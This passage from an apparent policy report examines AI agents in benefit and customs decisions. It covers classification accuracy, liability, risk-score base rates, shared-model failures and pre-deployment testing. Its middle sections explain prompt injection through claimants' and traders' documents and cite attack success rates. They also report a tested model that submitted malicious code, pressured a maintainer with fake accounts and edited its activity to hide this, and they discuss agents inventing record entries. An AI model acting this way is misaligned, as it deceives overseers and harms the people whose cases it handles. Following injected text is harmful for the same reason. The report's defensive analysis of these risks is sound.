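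| Yuvraj and Devarakonda | 200 US rulings | GPT-5 | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| | | Llama trained on rulings | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same 632 listings | Fixed sequence of steps | 64.2% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 370 simple products | DeepSeek V3.2 alone | 36.3% | – |
| | | Level-by-level search | 90.4% | – |
| | 370 hard products | DeepSeek V3.2 alone | 17.9% | – |
| | | Level-by-level search | 58.3% | – |

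At six digits, the 2026 result on the marketplace products is better than the 2025 one by about a dozen products out of 632, which could be chance. Neither 2026 study tested ten digits, so neither improves on the 46.8% result. All four studies used models well behind the strongest ones of December 2026, so their scores probably understate what a broker or an authority could achieve now, though only a new test would show by how much.

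Web search helped mainly with the national digits of the tariff code, which a model often has to look up. GPT-5's accuracy improved far more on these than at six digits. When Yang and colleagues gave the best agent the written decision rules that human experts use, its ten-digit accuracy fell by three percentage points.

The official labels used to score the system may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues re-examined the 226 products on which the system and the label disagreed at six digits. A language model judged each case first, and an expert with customs training confirmed or overruled its judgement. The system's code fit the rules better in 96 cases and the label did in 34. Another 83 were borderline and 13 had faulty data. If the 96 and the 13 count as correct, the system's accuracy rises to 81.5%. The paper gives 85.8%, which does not follow from its own counts. Even 81.5% may be too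 high, because nobody re-examined the 406 products on which the system and the label agreed, and both could be wrong on some of them. The experts' 95% presumably measures agreement with the same disputed labels, so it is uncertain too.

The system's first choice of four-digit heading was right for 75.0% of products, but the correct heading was among its top three for 91.5%. The second figure may be more useful to an office that keeps people involved. A human classifier who reads the three candidates and their notes could correct many of the system's mistakes, unless automation bias leads them to accept the first candidate.

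An authority also needs a system that flags products it can't classify. Wang and colleagues designed theirs to flag uncertain cases but did not measure how well this works. A customs authority has to deal with products that have missing details or disputed codes, but experts had revised or removed any such products in the test, so every product left had an agreed answer.

Vendors' own tests deserve more caution. Harmonize, which sells a classification tool, reports that the tool answered all 22 classification questions from the US customs broker exam correctly in February 2026. The company had improved the tool using its earlier mistakes on those questions, so the result doesn't show how well it handles new ones. Even on new questions, a perfect score out of 22 could come from a tool with a true accuracy of about 87%.

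### Agents that file

UPS, the parcel carrier, has published the clearest figures on filing customs declarations. On 29 August 2025 the United States ended duty-free entry for goods worth up to 800 dollars, so many more parcels needed a full declaration. PYMNTS's *UPS Automates 90% of Daily Customs Clearances With AI Agents* (2026) reports that in March 2025 about 13,000 packages a day needed dutiable clearance, and UPS handled 21% of them without manual intervention. By September 2025 it handled 90% of 112,000 packages a day this way.

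These percentages imply that UPS staff worked on about 10,300 packages a day in March and 11,200 in September, so automation absorbed nearly all of the growth. The 90% figure covers only work inside UPS and does not measure how many declarations were correct. The US customs agency still decided whether to release each package. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports more loosely that UPS uses AI to "digitally process" more than 90% of its cross-border transactions, which does not necessarily mean that no person was involved.

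UPS acts as a customs broker, but many companies that sell AI tools for declarations do not have a broker's licence. In the United States, preparing a declaration for someone else is "customs business", which the law reserves for licensed brokers. The US customs agency first addressed an AI tool in this context in January 2026, in ruling HQ H350722, which concerned a foreign online platform that connects importers with brokers.

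According to *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the platform may suggest codes of up to six digits as general information unconnected to a particular import. It may not give eight- or ten-digit codes to customers who have hired a broker through the platform, because it would then be directing how they and the broker fill in the declaration. The agency also treated the platform's tool for scanning shipping documents, which can copy the data into a draft declaration, as customs business, although reading an invoice takes less judgement than classifying goods. Evidently, work counts as customs business if it goes into a declaration, however simple the technology.

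Finn (2026), in *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI*, says that a tool may still be allowed if it gives only general guidance, operates separately from broker services and carries a meaningful disclaimer. The platform is also not allowed to act as an intermediary when an importer and broker sign a power of attorney. A vendor could obtain a licence or sell its software to brokers who do the filing themselves.

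The ruling concerns who needs a licence. It does not appear to require a licensed broker to check each code its own software produces, and importers may file for themselves without a licence. Thomson Reuters' *AI and reasonable care in trade compliance* concludes that a human in the loop is now a legal requirement, but the two law firms' summaries don't support so broad a reading. Brokers do have a separate duty to supervise their business responsibly, and a broker that never checked its software's work would have trouble showing that it had met this duty.

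### Who is liable for a false declaration

The people and companies behind a declaration are responsible for it, whatever software they used. In the EU, whoever lodges the declaration is responsible for its accuracy, and a broker who lodges it for a client shares that responsibility. US law requires the importer of record, the party legally responsible for the entry, to use reasonable care. It penalises false statements that matter to the decision, even if they are only negligent. The penalty can reach twice the lost duty for negligence and the full domestic value of the goods for fraud.

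It is less clear how much checking counts as reasonable care with an AI agent. An importer that accepts every code from a tool it has never tested is in a weak position. Strix Smart, a customs software vendor, advises checking the documents that the software flags and spot-checking some that it doesn't. That seems a sensible minimum. The importer may be able to recover its losses from the software supplier under their contract, but it still owes the duty to the customs authority.

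Liability is harder to settle if the authority's own tool suggested the code. EU law waives duty when the authority made an error that the importer could not reasonably have detected, as long as the importer acted in good faith and followed the rules. A wrong suggestion from an official tool might qualify as such an error, but merely accepting the importer's wrong code normally would not.

### Risk scores and rare violations

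A customs risk score uses data such as the declared goods, the price, the route and the importer's record. It can be useful and still be wrong about most of the parcels it flags, because illegal parcels are rare.

Suppose that 1,000,000 parcels arrive and 1,000 of them are illegal. The system catches 90% of the illegal parcels and wrongly flags 2% of the legal ones:

- illegal parcels flagged: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900
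- legal parcels flagged: 0.02 × 999,000 = 19,980
- all flagged parcels: 20,880
- share of flagged parcels that are illegal: 900 ÷ 20,880 = 4.3%

About 96% of the flagged parcels are legal, and the system still misses 100 illegal ones. Inspecting the flagged parcels takes 3,480 hours at ten minutes each. If the system still detected 90% of illegal parcels, it could wrongly flag only 0.09% of legal ones for half of its flags to be correct. If 1% of parcels were illegal instead of 0.1%, about 31% of the original system's flags would be correct. A vendor's figure for the share of correct flags therefore means little unless the vendor also states how common violations were in its test.

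The system is still far better than chance. Officials who opened 20,880 parcels at random would expect to find about 21 illegal ones, while the same number of flagged parcels contains 900. But such a score justifies only a closer look, because an authority that automatically refused every flagged parcel would wrongly refuse 22 legal ones for each illegal one it stopped.

An inspection is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that a parcel is illegal, *L* is the harm from releasing an illegal parcel and *c* is the cost of inspecting and delaying a parcel. Of the 20,880 flagged parcels, 900 are illegal, so the harm from one wrongful release has to be at least 23 times the cost of one inspection. Five euros of unpaid duty won't meet that test, but the harm from a toy that could choke a child easily does. The figure of 23 is an average over all flagged parcels.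 Parcels just above the threshold are less likely to be illegal, so the harm has to be greater still to justify inspecting them. An authority should therefore set different thresholds for unpaid duty, counterfeits and dangerous goods.

A wrongful hold can also do much more harm than wasting ten minutes of an official's time. After the US exemption ended, Supply Chain Dive reported that customs was holding some parcels for long periods and that some were eventually disposed of. UPS blamed missing or incomplete information, according to Fox Business' *UPS may begin disposing of imported packages over customs issues*. Many of those holds were probably lawful, but a recipient could lose a parcel in the same way through a mistaken hold.

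As with overpaid benefits, complaints mostly reveal one kind of error, which in customs is wrongful holds. An authority that uses complaints to set its threshold for holding goods will tend to release too much, while one that fears a scandal may hold too much.

### Systems that help authorities decide

Lithuania uses AI to examine X-ray images of trucks and railway wagons, about 1,000 a day when all its border posts are open. The system, DIRVA, finds the matching declaration, looks for anomalies and ranks vehicles by risk. The WTO's *Smarter Screening* states that an analyst always decides whether officials inspect a vehicle. Analysts have up to 30 minutes for a train, which can have around 60 wagons, or about 30 seconds per wagon. They have to rely heavily on the ranking, so a low score may be enough, in practice, for many wagons to pass without inspection.

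South Korea gives software more influence over release. Its customs service uses models to score shipments for risk and clears those with low scores faster. It retrains the models daily (WTO, *Experience Sharing Session, 12-13 March 2025*, 2025). Frequent retraining helps the models adapt to new smuggling methods, but it can also entrench mistakes if the service records uninspected shipments as legal. Two of Korea's inspection centres provide a partial safeguard by X-raying every e-commerce shipment, whatever its score.

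China's customs software automatically compares foreign inspection and quarantine certificates with the other data on a shipment, and officers review only the results it flags. It processed 286,000 certificates in 2024. According to the WTO, the automatic check takes 109 seconds, about a tenth of the time a manual check takes. The WTO also reports that the system has reduced errors and missed inspections, but it gives no error rate.

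Abu Dhabi's Clearance.AI comes closest to letting AI handle a consignment from start to finish. An importer scans an invoice for unrestricted goods, and the system extracts and verifies the data and "completes clearance requests". It also compares declared values with reference prices and analyses cleared transactions for discrepancies. Abu Dhabi Customs announced the system in October 2025 without giving accuracy figures, and it is unclear from the announcement whether "completes" means that the system approves requests or only prepares them. India is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the chairman of its customs board called for faster use of AI to create a "near-touchless" experience for businesses, according to IANS's *AI, real-time analytics key to reducing Customs transaction costs* (2026).

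### When both sides make the same mistake

Clearance.AI's self-clearance combines filing and checking in one system. Elsewhere the importer and the authority have separate systems, but their judgements may still not be independent. Suppose the broker's agent gives the PLA filament the code 3907.70. The authority's model uses the same description and chooses the same code because that subheading names polylactic acid. Nothing then prompts an official to look at the consignment, and the authority may even record the agreement as evidence that the code was right.

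If each system misclassifies 10% of goods and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of goods. If they make exactly the same errors, both are wrong on 10%, and comparing their answers reveals none of those errors. Real systems will fall between these two cases.

The study by Zhang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often two models agree on a code that differs from the official label. They ran a large and a smaller version of Qwen through the same steps. The two models gave the same six-digit code for 489 of the 632 products, but the larger model's code matched the label for only 406 of the 632. The models therefore shared a code that differed from the label for at least 83 products, or 17% of the 489. Some of those labels are probably wrong, so not all 83 are errors. Models from different companies may share fewer mistakes, though they learn from much of the same text.

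A second source of evidence is therefore more useful to an authority than a second model. X-ray images, laboratory samples, measurements of the filament and data sheets obtained directly from the manufacturer do not depend on the words in the declaration. A rules engine could also stop any declaration that puts a strand, sheet or tube under headings 39.01 to 39.14, because the legal note excludes those forms. This rule would catch the filament error even if every language model in the chain made it.

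### Audit after release

Later audits can catch errors that were too small to raise a risk score. If the broker's agent leaves out the 1,500 euros of freight, the EU loses 90 euros of duty on each consignment. The declared value is still plausible, and 90 euros is too little to justify holding the goods. But the agent will probably repeat the error on every shipment, and the authority can normally claim unpaid duty for three years. With one consignment a month, the importer would owe 3,240 euros on goods it has long since sold at prices that didn't include the missing duty.

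To find this error, auditors have to compare the declarations with the importer's payments to the shipping company. An audit system that only rereads the declarations will miss it because their figures add up. Auditors who choose cases by risk score will also tend to miss errors that don't raise the score, so they need to choose some inspections and audits at random. Once they find a wrong code or value, they should identify the software that produced it and check its other declarations, including those on which importers paid too much.

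## Manipulated documents, mass applications and agents that exceed their instructions

A misread payslip or an omitted freight charge is usually an accident. Claimants and traders can also mislead an AI agent deliberately, because it reads text they supply. A rules engine is much harder to mislead this way, because it only calculates with the numbers entered in its fields. Agents also make it easier to submit applications, sometimes take actions nobody requested, and may all depend on the same few models.

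### Text that an agent takes as an instruction

Prompt injection means placing text in material that an agent reads so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. A claimant's letter or a trader's invoice could contain a sentence addressed to the software, possibly in a form that a human reader would miss.

This is possible because a language model receives the agency's instructions, the claimant's letter and the results of register checks as one sequence of text. A well-written database program, by contrast, keeps commands and data apart, so nothing a claimant types in the "surname" field can change what the program does. Developers train the model to give priority to the agency's instructions, but that is a learned tendency, and nobody can list its exceptions in advance. The attacker doesn't need access to the agency's computers because, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats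 and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, it is enough to place text where the agent will read it. Anyone can do that by sending an application to a benefit office.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested attacks on language models in six industrial tasks, including customs work. In the customs task, five models read invented shipping manifests, assigned HS codes and flagged restricted substances. The researchers added malicious text either to the document or to the end of the prompt. These attacks succeeded in 59.0% of the customs trials, the lowest rate among the six tasks. Across all six tasks, malicious text in the document, which a trader could add, succeeded 57.0% of the time.

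Those averages probably overstate the danger to an agency that uses a strong model, because three of the five models were small ones that anyone can download. Attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time against the weakest of these and 10.7% against Anthropic's Claude model. None of the instructions to abandon its task worked on the Claude model, but 45% of the attempts to make it record false information did. Watson and colleagues suggest that such text resembles a normal request to correct a mistake. A dishonest applicant would also want this kind of attack to succeed more than any other.

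Newer models resist prompt injection better, though none is immune. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. The injected text also disrupted the agents' work. GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its tasks without an attack and 62.6% with one. The rates come from different scenarios, so they can't be compared directly, and stronger models have since replaced most of the ones tested.

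A low success rate per attempt protects an agency less if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose a trader files 100 declarations, each carrying an attempt with a 0.5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. A benefit claimant gets far fewer attempts, and each leaves evidence in a file under the claimant's name.

There does not seem to be a published case of prompt injection against a benefit or customs agent, but it is already happening outside government. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) reports injected instructions on live web pages, some aimed at customer-support agents and hiring systems. A few templates accounted for most cases, so an office that finds such text in one file should search its other files for the same wording.

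### What stops injected text, and what gets through

Suppose the importer of the PLA filament supplies a data sheet with an injected instruction to release the goods. If a single agent reads the sheet, picks the code and releases the consignment, the instruction could work. A safer design has three parts.

**Separating data from instructions.** If the model only fills in a fixed list of facts and a rules engine decides on release, an instruction in the data sheet to release the goods can't reach the rules engine, because the list has no field for it. Marking the document as "data" in the prompt also helps, but the model can still follow instructions in it.

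**Narrow permissions** limit the damage from a successful attack. The model that reads documents cannot release goods, change a bank account or open another person's record.

**Checks outside the model.** A false diameter or price can be in the right format for its field, so it passes both of the other defences. To catch it, the authority needs evidence that does not come from the importer. Watson and colleagues also recommend comparing several sources.

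The model can sometimes warn of an attack. In one procurement trial, the Claude model reported an embedded instruction to change a price to 0.01 dollars and kept the true total of 11,040 dollars. In another, its warning about a suspicious passage included the confidential reference number that the attack was meant to extract. These warnings are useful, but an agency can't rely on them to keep attacks out, so it should have people attack the whole system before launch.

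An alarm should go to an official rather than trigger a refusal, because a claimant may have copied a letter from a website or received it from an adviser without knowing what else it contained.

### Forged evidence

Of these defences, only the outside checks work against a forged payslip, because it contains no instruction. Forgers used to need some skill, and they often reused a template that staff learned to recognise. Image and text generators remove much of the effort and can make every document look different.

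Government agencies have already encountered this risk. Canada's immigration department confirmed that it has found fraudulent applications generated with AI but would not say how many, according to *AI Reshaping Canada's Immigration Fraud Battle* (Alota, 2026). In the United States, a board that hears disputes over federal contracts found that a contractor may have used the AI model Grok to alter financial statements. If the Department of Veterans Affairs had not noticed, it would have faced a claim inflated by more than 1.1 million dollars, according to *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (Washington Technology, 2026). *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (Information Age, 2026) describes people manipulating payslips and bank statements to get home loans. Benefit offices rely on the same kinds of documents, though the article's headline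 figure does not measure fraud by benefit claimants.

Since January 2024, Brazil's INSS has used software to check medical certificates for sickness benefits of up to 180 days that it grants without an examination. The software checks the doctor's name, signature and registration number, and the address the file came from, according to A Gazeta do Acre (2024). A forger can copy the doctor's details from a genuine certificate. It would be harder to defeat a check in which INSS asks the doctor's practice whether it issued the certificate to that patient.

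Testing whether a document "looks like AI" is a poor substitute for checking whether its contents are true. The Canadian department says applicants and their representatives increasingly use AI to prepare letters and forms, and many of those letters will be truthful. A detector would flag a letter from an honest applicant who needed help with the language, but pass a genuine payslip after someone had changed one digit by hand.

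### Surges of AI-assisted requests

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (August 2026), Schmitz, Hammond and Chan studied what happens when AI makes it easier to send requests to government. They define flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI use and strains the service. They searched 12 countries and found 84 possible cases in 11 of them. Nine concerned benefits and social protection, while courts and legal services had the most, with 19.

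A case counted only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation, and an official or a reputable outside source had blamed AI. Of the 2,288 services considered, 84 (3.7%) met all three criteria. An official blamed AI in 58 of these cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26.

In 87% of the cases, people used a language model to write text and did the rest by hand. Agents that find the website and submit the form themselves rarely appear in the cases, but officials would have trouble recognising them because a short form completed by an agent looks like any other. Complexity rose in 90% of cases and volume in 60%. Some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, received letters of more than 4,000 pages.

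The evidence on causes is weaker than these counts suggest. Only 25 cases have figures over time, and in some of those the rise began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. A new law or a recession can also increase demand. Schmitz and colleagues state that their data cannot show how much of any surge AI caused, or how common such surges are. Flooding has very likely begun in government, because so many officials in different countries are unlikely to all be mistaken, but nobody knows its size.

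Their risk matrix rates a service on how likely a flood is and how much damage it would do. Likelihood depends on what AI agents can do, who has access to them, how easily they can use the service's website, how much effort an application takes and what it is worth. Severity depends on the office's spare capacity, its legal duties to process each request, and what each successful request costs. Applying some of these factors to two decisions gives very different results:

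| Factor | First claim for disability benefit | Declaration for a low-value parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of applying | High, so AI help may bring many new claims | Low, and carriers already automate much of it |
| Value to the applicant | Often a year's income or more | A few euros of duty |
| Limit on numbers | Usually one open claim per person | None, except the number of parcels |
| Cost to the state of each success | High | Low |

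Disability benefit is more exposed because its difficult form has kept the number of claims down. This fits the study's general conclusion that the near-term risk is highest where applications are complicated and a successful one is worth a lot of money.

### Fees against fair access

Many of the extra claims will be legitimate. Schmitz and colleagues found that most cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith, while a minority were frauds or organised campaigns. Some governments budget on the assumption that many entitled people will never apply. Britain's benefits ministry, for example, bases its forecasts on past take-up. If AI helps more of these people apply, the budget will be too small even if every new award is correct.

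Fees, in-person appointments and limits on the number of requests are the fastest ways to stop a surge. Governments had already made access harder in 14 of the 84 cases, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. But a fee selects applicants by their ability to pay. A €20 fee would hardly deter a fraudster who expects €5,000, even though it may equal several days' food for a family entitled to that amount. Charging for a welfare application is also illegal in many places.

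In-person checks can lengthen queues. In 2025 Brazil's government cut the maximum length of a sickness benefit granted on documents alone from 180 days to 30, for reasons unconnected with AI. O Popular reports that the social security ministry and INSS warned that the change would push the queue for medical examinations to 3.6 million people by the end of the year. The government then softened the transition.

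Schmitz and colleagues prefer to prepare in advance, above all with digital identity, which lets an office enforce a limit per person and fill in facts it already holds. That is harder when agents apply on citizens' behalf. In Information Age's *Can you do my tax?* (2026), Jonathon Thorpe, deputy head of Services Australia, said that "we don't have the plumbing necessary for agentic identity". He also could not yet say who is responsible if a citizen's agent makes a mistake.

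An agency that uses an AI agent to decide claims can absorb a surge that would overwhelm its officials, but the cases referred to them still pile up. Suppose the agent handles 100,000 claims a year and refers 15% to officials. AI help with applications then brings in 50,000 more claims from people the old form had put off, and 25% of these need an official because the claimants' circumstances are more complicated. Claims have risen by half, but the officials' workload has risen by 83%, from 15,000 cases to 27,500. If the agency responds by letting the agent decide more of the difficult cases, it weakens the safeguard of review by officials, even though no one decided to weaken it.

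### Agents that go beyond their instructions

An agent can also go wrong when nobody is attacking it. If a payslip is missing, the agent might guess the applicant's income or look for it in a record it had no reason to open. It might also write "income confirmed with employer" without contacting anyone. The invented confirmation is the worst of these errors because an official who later checks the file will see no reason to look further.

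Government bodies have received documents containing invented facts, though the known examples came from outsiders. The US Government Accountability Office could not find four decisions that a cleaning company had cited in a procurement dispute, and the company apologised for errors that looked like the work of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Janitor Firm Loses Protest of VA Procurement, Ducks AI Sanction* (2026). Moore and Hudson's *You Can't Spell Sanction without "A" and "I"* describes similar filings before several other federal tribunals. A tribunal can check whether a cited decision exists, but it is much harder to disprove a claim that a phone call took place.

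The most serious known example of an agent exceeding its task comes from a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI (October 2026), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but caused no real-world harm.

The test is weak evidence of how often an agent would misbehave in casework. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had open internet access and no filters against misuse, and that a faulty prompt sometimes led them to believe they could only succeed by going beyond the task. A benefit agent that can reach only three registers and a letter template lacks that access and has a different kind of task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a rate of nine runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, but this rate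 can't be applied to benefit claims.

When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that this would harm real people. An agency therefore can't establish that an agent will respect a limit by asking whether it understands the limit. Nor should it treat the agent's own summary as proof of what the agent did. The registers and the telephone system should keep logs that the agent cannot change, so that software can check a claim such as "income confirmed with employer" against the list of calls.

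A better model may not solve this. In a separate analysis of its cyber tests, AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, and that more capable models did not clearly do so more or less often. The risk for benefit and customs agents in operation is still inferred from such tests.

### One model in many offices

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, whereas mistakes vary between officials. Suppose that 50 benefit offices use AI agents and that each model has a 5% chance each year of developing a serious fault, for example from a supplier's update. If every office uses a different model and the faults are independent, two or three offices will have a faulty system in an average year. If all 50 share one model, there is a 95% chance that none has a fault and a 5% chance that all do.

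The average number of faulty offices is 2.5 in both cases, but the second case is much harder to detect and repair. If three offices out of 50 suddenly refuse twice as many claims, somebody will ask why, but if all 50 do, the rise may look like a change in the economy. Offices with working systems can also lend staff to a neighbour whose system has failed, which is impossible if every office has stopped its agent at the same time. An injected text that works in one office will probably work in the others too.

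Governments have seen this problem in conventional software, for example in the ambiguous question on INSS's maternity form. For language models, the evidence comes from tests. The two Qwen models with overlapping customs errors came from one family, but models from different companies also share weaknesses. He and Zharmagambetov found attack strategies that worked across several model families and in 21 of their 41 scenarios, and Järviniemi and colleagues saw behaviour similar to that of Mythos 5 in other companies' models. Buying from two suppliers therefore reduces shared faults but does not remove them. There is a strong argument that one faulty model could cause wrong decisions in many offices at once, but it is still only an argument.

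Sharing a model also has advantages. Fifty offices can together pay for a thorough test that none of them could afford alone, and one correction fixes the error in all of them. A government that chooses a shared model can keep much of this benefit if it introduces each update in a few offices first and leaves the rest on the old version for some weeks. The offices that have not yet updated then provide a comparison, which is missing when every office runs the same version.

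## Testing before any real decision is made

A fault in a model that 50 offices share does no harm if they find it before the model decides anything. To test an AI agent, an agency runs it on cases whose correct outcome is already known and counts the mistakes. The hard parts are establishing the correct outcomes, choosing enough cases of the right kind, and agreeing beforehand which results would stop the launch. The work has seven steps:

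1. Write down what the law requires.
2. Build test cases with agreed answers, including rare and hard ones.
3. Measure how well staff decide the same cases.
4. Set the pass marks.
5. Run the agent on every case, more than once.
6. Attack it.
7. Let it decide real cases without effect while staff decide them as before (shadow running).

### Does due process require a test?

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the government must hold a hearing before it stops someone's disability benefit. It held that a hearing afterwards was enough, and named three factors that determine how much procedure the constitution requires:

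- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the procedure wrongly deprives someone of that interest, and how far extra safeguards would reduce the risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

Ho and colleagues argue that nobody can weigh the second factor without an error rate. If an agency doesn't know how often its agent wrongly refuses claims, neither the agency nor a court can tell whether a second check would be worth its cost. Ho and colleagues also cite administrative law, which forbids decisions that ignore an important aspect of a problem, and federal purchasing rules, which encourage agencies to test unproven products before full deployment.

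They concede that none of this amounts to an explicit, binding duty to evaluate AI. Courts weigh the three factors case by case, and the federal lawsuit over MiDAS depended largely on the wording of notices, not on how Michigan had designed or tested the system. A Missouri court went further and ordered the state's SNAP agency to report its call waiting times and the share of refusals caused by missed interviews. That case concerned an understaffed human service, so it suggests that a duty to measure should cover people as well as software. The argument is convincing as an account of what the *Mathews* test needs in order to work, but less so as a prediction of what judges will order.

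### Three questions for 26 chatbots

Ho and colleagues also showed that little testing is needed to find faults. They found chatbots for unemployment claimants in 26 states and asked each one how to file a claim, which documents to supply, and whether someone who quits for health reasons can qualify. Fourteen chatbots gave a helpful answer to the first question, eight to the second and six to the third. Georgia had announced that its chatbot identified requests correctly 99% of the time, but it failed to list the documents a claimant needs.

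Five of the chatbots appeared to use generative AI, and the researchers asked each of them eleven more detailed questions. Indiana's chatbot answered ten correctly, while South Dakota's answered three. The five mostly handled legal nuance well, and none accepted the false claim that unhappiness with a boss is enough to qualify. They were worse at dates and arithmetic. Florida's chatbot correctly stated that total earnings must be at least 1.5 times those of the best quarter, but wrongly concluded that 7,000 dollars was too little for someone who earned 3,000 in their best quarter.

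These chatbots give information but don't make decisions. Eleven questions are also too few to measure accuracy, since ten right answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 59% and almost 100%. But a single test question exposed Florida's error, which is the kind that would make an agent refuse an eligible person.

### The legal standard and the agreed answers

The agency must test the system against the statute rather than its own business rules, which can fall behind the law, as they did in Australia's compliance scheme. For each legal condition, the agency should record the provision and its dates, the evidence that proves the condition, and what the agency must do when that evidence is missing. For SNAP, states can start with the Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP System Integrity Review Tool*, a federal checklist, though it does not list every policy a system must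 contain.

An agency needs two sets of test cases. The first is a random sample of past cases, which shows how often the agent makes mistakes. Experts choose the second set from rare or difficult cases. It shows what kinds of mistakes the agent makes, but the agency can't use it to estimate the overall error rate. This set might include a claim that an adult files for a child, a payslip with an unclear pay period, and a wage register that doesn't respond. If the register doesn't respond, the agent should wait or refer the case, and it fails the test if it writes "income confirmed".

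To set the correct answer for each test case, two experienced officials should decide it independently, using the original documents, and a third should settle any differences. Past decisions can't serve as the correct answers because some of them were wrong. If trained people still disagree after discussing a case, the correct answer is for the agent to refer it to an official.

The expected answer for each test case should include the facts and the amount as well as the outcome. An agent that misreads the pay frequency on a payslip may correctly award the benefit but pay the wrong amount. The answer for the PLA filament should include its diameter as well as its HS code. The *Medicaid Enterprise Systems (MES) Testing Guidance Framework* from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, similarly calls for a stated result and a pass or fail condition for every step of a test case. It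 also calls for testers to be independent of the developers.

CMS recommends testing with artificial data wherever practical, to protect privacy. But artificial files tend to be tidier than real ones, so an agency that tests only with them will learn little about how its agent reads a blurred scan. The agency also needs to test with real documents in which the names have been replaced.

### How well staff decide now

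An agent with a 3% error rate is an improvement on staff who make mistakes in 8% of the same cases, but worse than staff who make mistakes in 1%. The British government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* advises departments to document exactly how the existing process works before they introduce AI. Once staff have begun to see the agent's recommendations, it is too late to measure how they decide without them.

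The best American precedent is the telephone help line of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. According to Ho and colleagues, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, first checked the line in 1978 and found that 87% of answers were correct. In 1987 it found that 38% were wrong or incomplete. The service may have become worse, but the GAO had also improved its questions and sampling. The IRS disputed the method and built its own system of test calls in 1988, and within a year the two bodies' results agreed. In 2023 the IRS put the accuracy of its tax-law answers at 91.4%, based on a random sample of recorded calls.

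The IRS also tested software that showed staff which questions to ask callers. Accuracy appeared to rise by 21 percentage points, but the GAO noted that nobody had checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused further funding until the IRS had done more tests. An agency whose agent refers difficult cases to officials has to test the agent and officials together too, since officials can misjudge those cases even when the agent works well.

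### How many cases are enough

Suppose that an agent refuses *n* claims in a test and none of the refusals is wrong. If its true rate of wrongful refusal is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately:

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

To show that the error rate among refusals is below 0.5%, the agency needs 600 refusals with no errors. If the agent refuses a fifth of all claims, the test requires 3,000 claims.

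A pass mark of zero errors will also stop many good agents. An agent with a true rate of 0.1%, five times better than the limit, has only a 55% chance of getting through 600 refusals without a mistake. A larger test can allow an error or two and still support the same conclusion:

| Wrongful refusals allowed | Refusals needed to show a rate below 0.5% | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
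|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 55% |
| 1 | 950 | 75% |
| 2 | 1,260 | 87% |

The agent can work badly for one group even when its average result is good, so the agency needs a separate sample of 600 refusals for each group it wants to examine. If people who apply in a foreign language account for 2% of refusals, the agency would have to draw about 30,000 refusals at random to find 600 of theirs. It takes much less work to select extra cases from that group and report its result separately.

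The bound assumes that the cases are a random sample of those the agent will face and that reviewers notice every wrongful refusal. If reviewers notice only 80% of wrongful refusals and find none among 600 refusals, the upper bound on the wrongful share is about 0.63%, not 0.5%.

Wrongful releases at customs are harder to test for. If one parcel in 1,000 is illegal, an authority would have to open about 600,000 randomly chosen parcels to find 600 illegal ones. It can use past seizures instead, but those include only parcels that its old methods caught. To cover some of what those methods missed, it can also send test parcels with known contents through the system.

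### Running the same case again

Testers need to run each case through an AI agent several times, whereas a rules engine needs only one run. A language model usually picks words partly at random, so an agent may grant a claim on Monday and refuse the identical claim on Tuesday. An agent that is right 95% of the time has only a 66% chance of being right in all of eight independent runs (0.95⁸).

Runs are seldom fully independent. At the other extreme, the agent might fail on the same 5% of cases every time and get the other 95% right in all eight runs. Average accuracy is 95% either way, so testers can distinguish the two patterns only by running each file repeatedly. When errors are independent, a claimant's result depends partly on luck. Repeated failure on the same cases means the agent mishandles a particular kind of case, and developers can look for the cause.

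Paired tests can reveal another kind of inconsistency. The tester copies a file, changes one fact that should not matter, such as the claimant's name, and compares the outcomes. A paired test that changed only the parent's nationality would have shown that the Dutch risk model scored otherwise identical parents differently. For customs, the tester might change the importer's name or reword the description of the goods.

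Suppose the outcomes differ in 12 of 1,000 pairs, and 10 of those 12 go against the foreign-sounding name. If the name had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, which is reason enough to investigate. The tester should also run pairs of identical cases, because some of the 12 differences may be the agent's ordinary variation. Other pairs should differ in a fact that does matter, such as income one dollar below the limit in one case and one dollar above it in the other, to check that the outcome changes.

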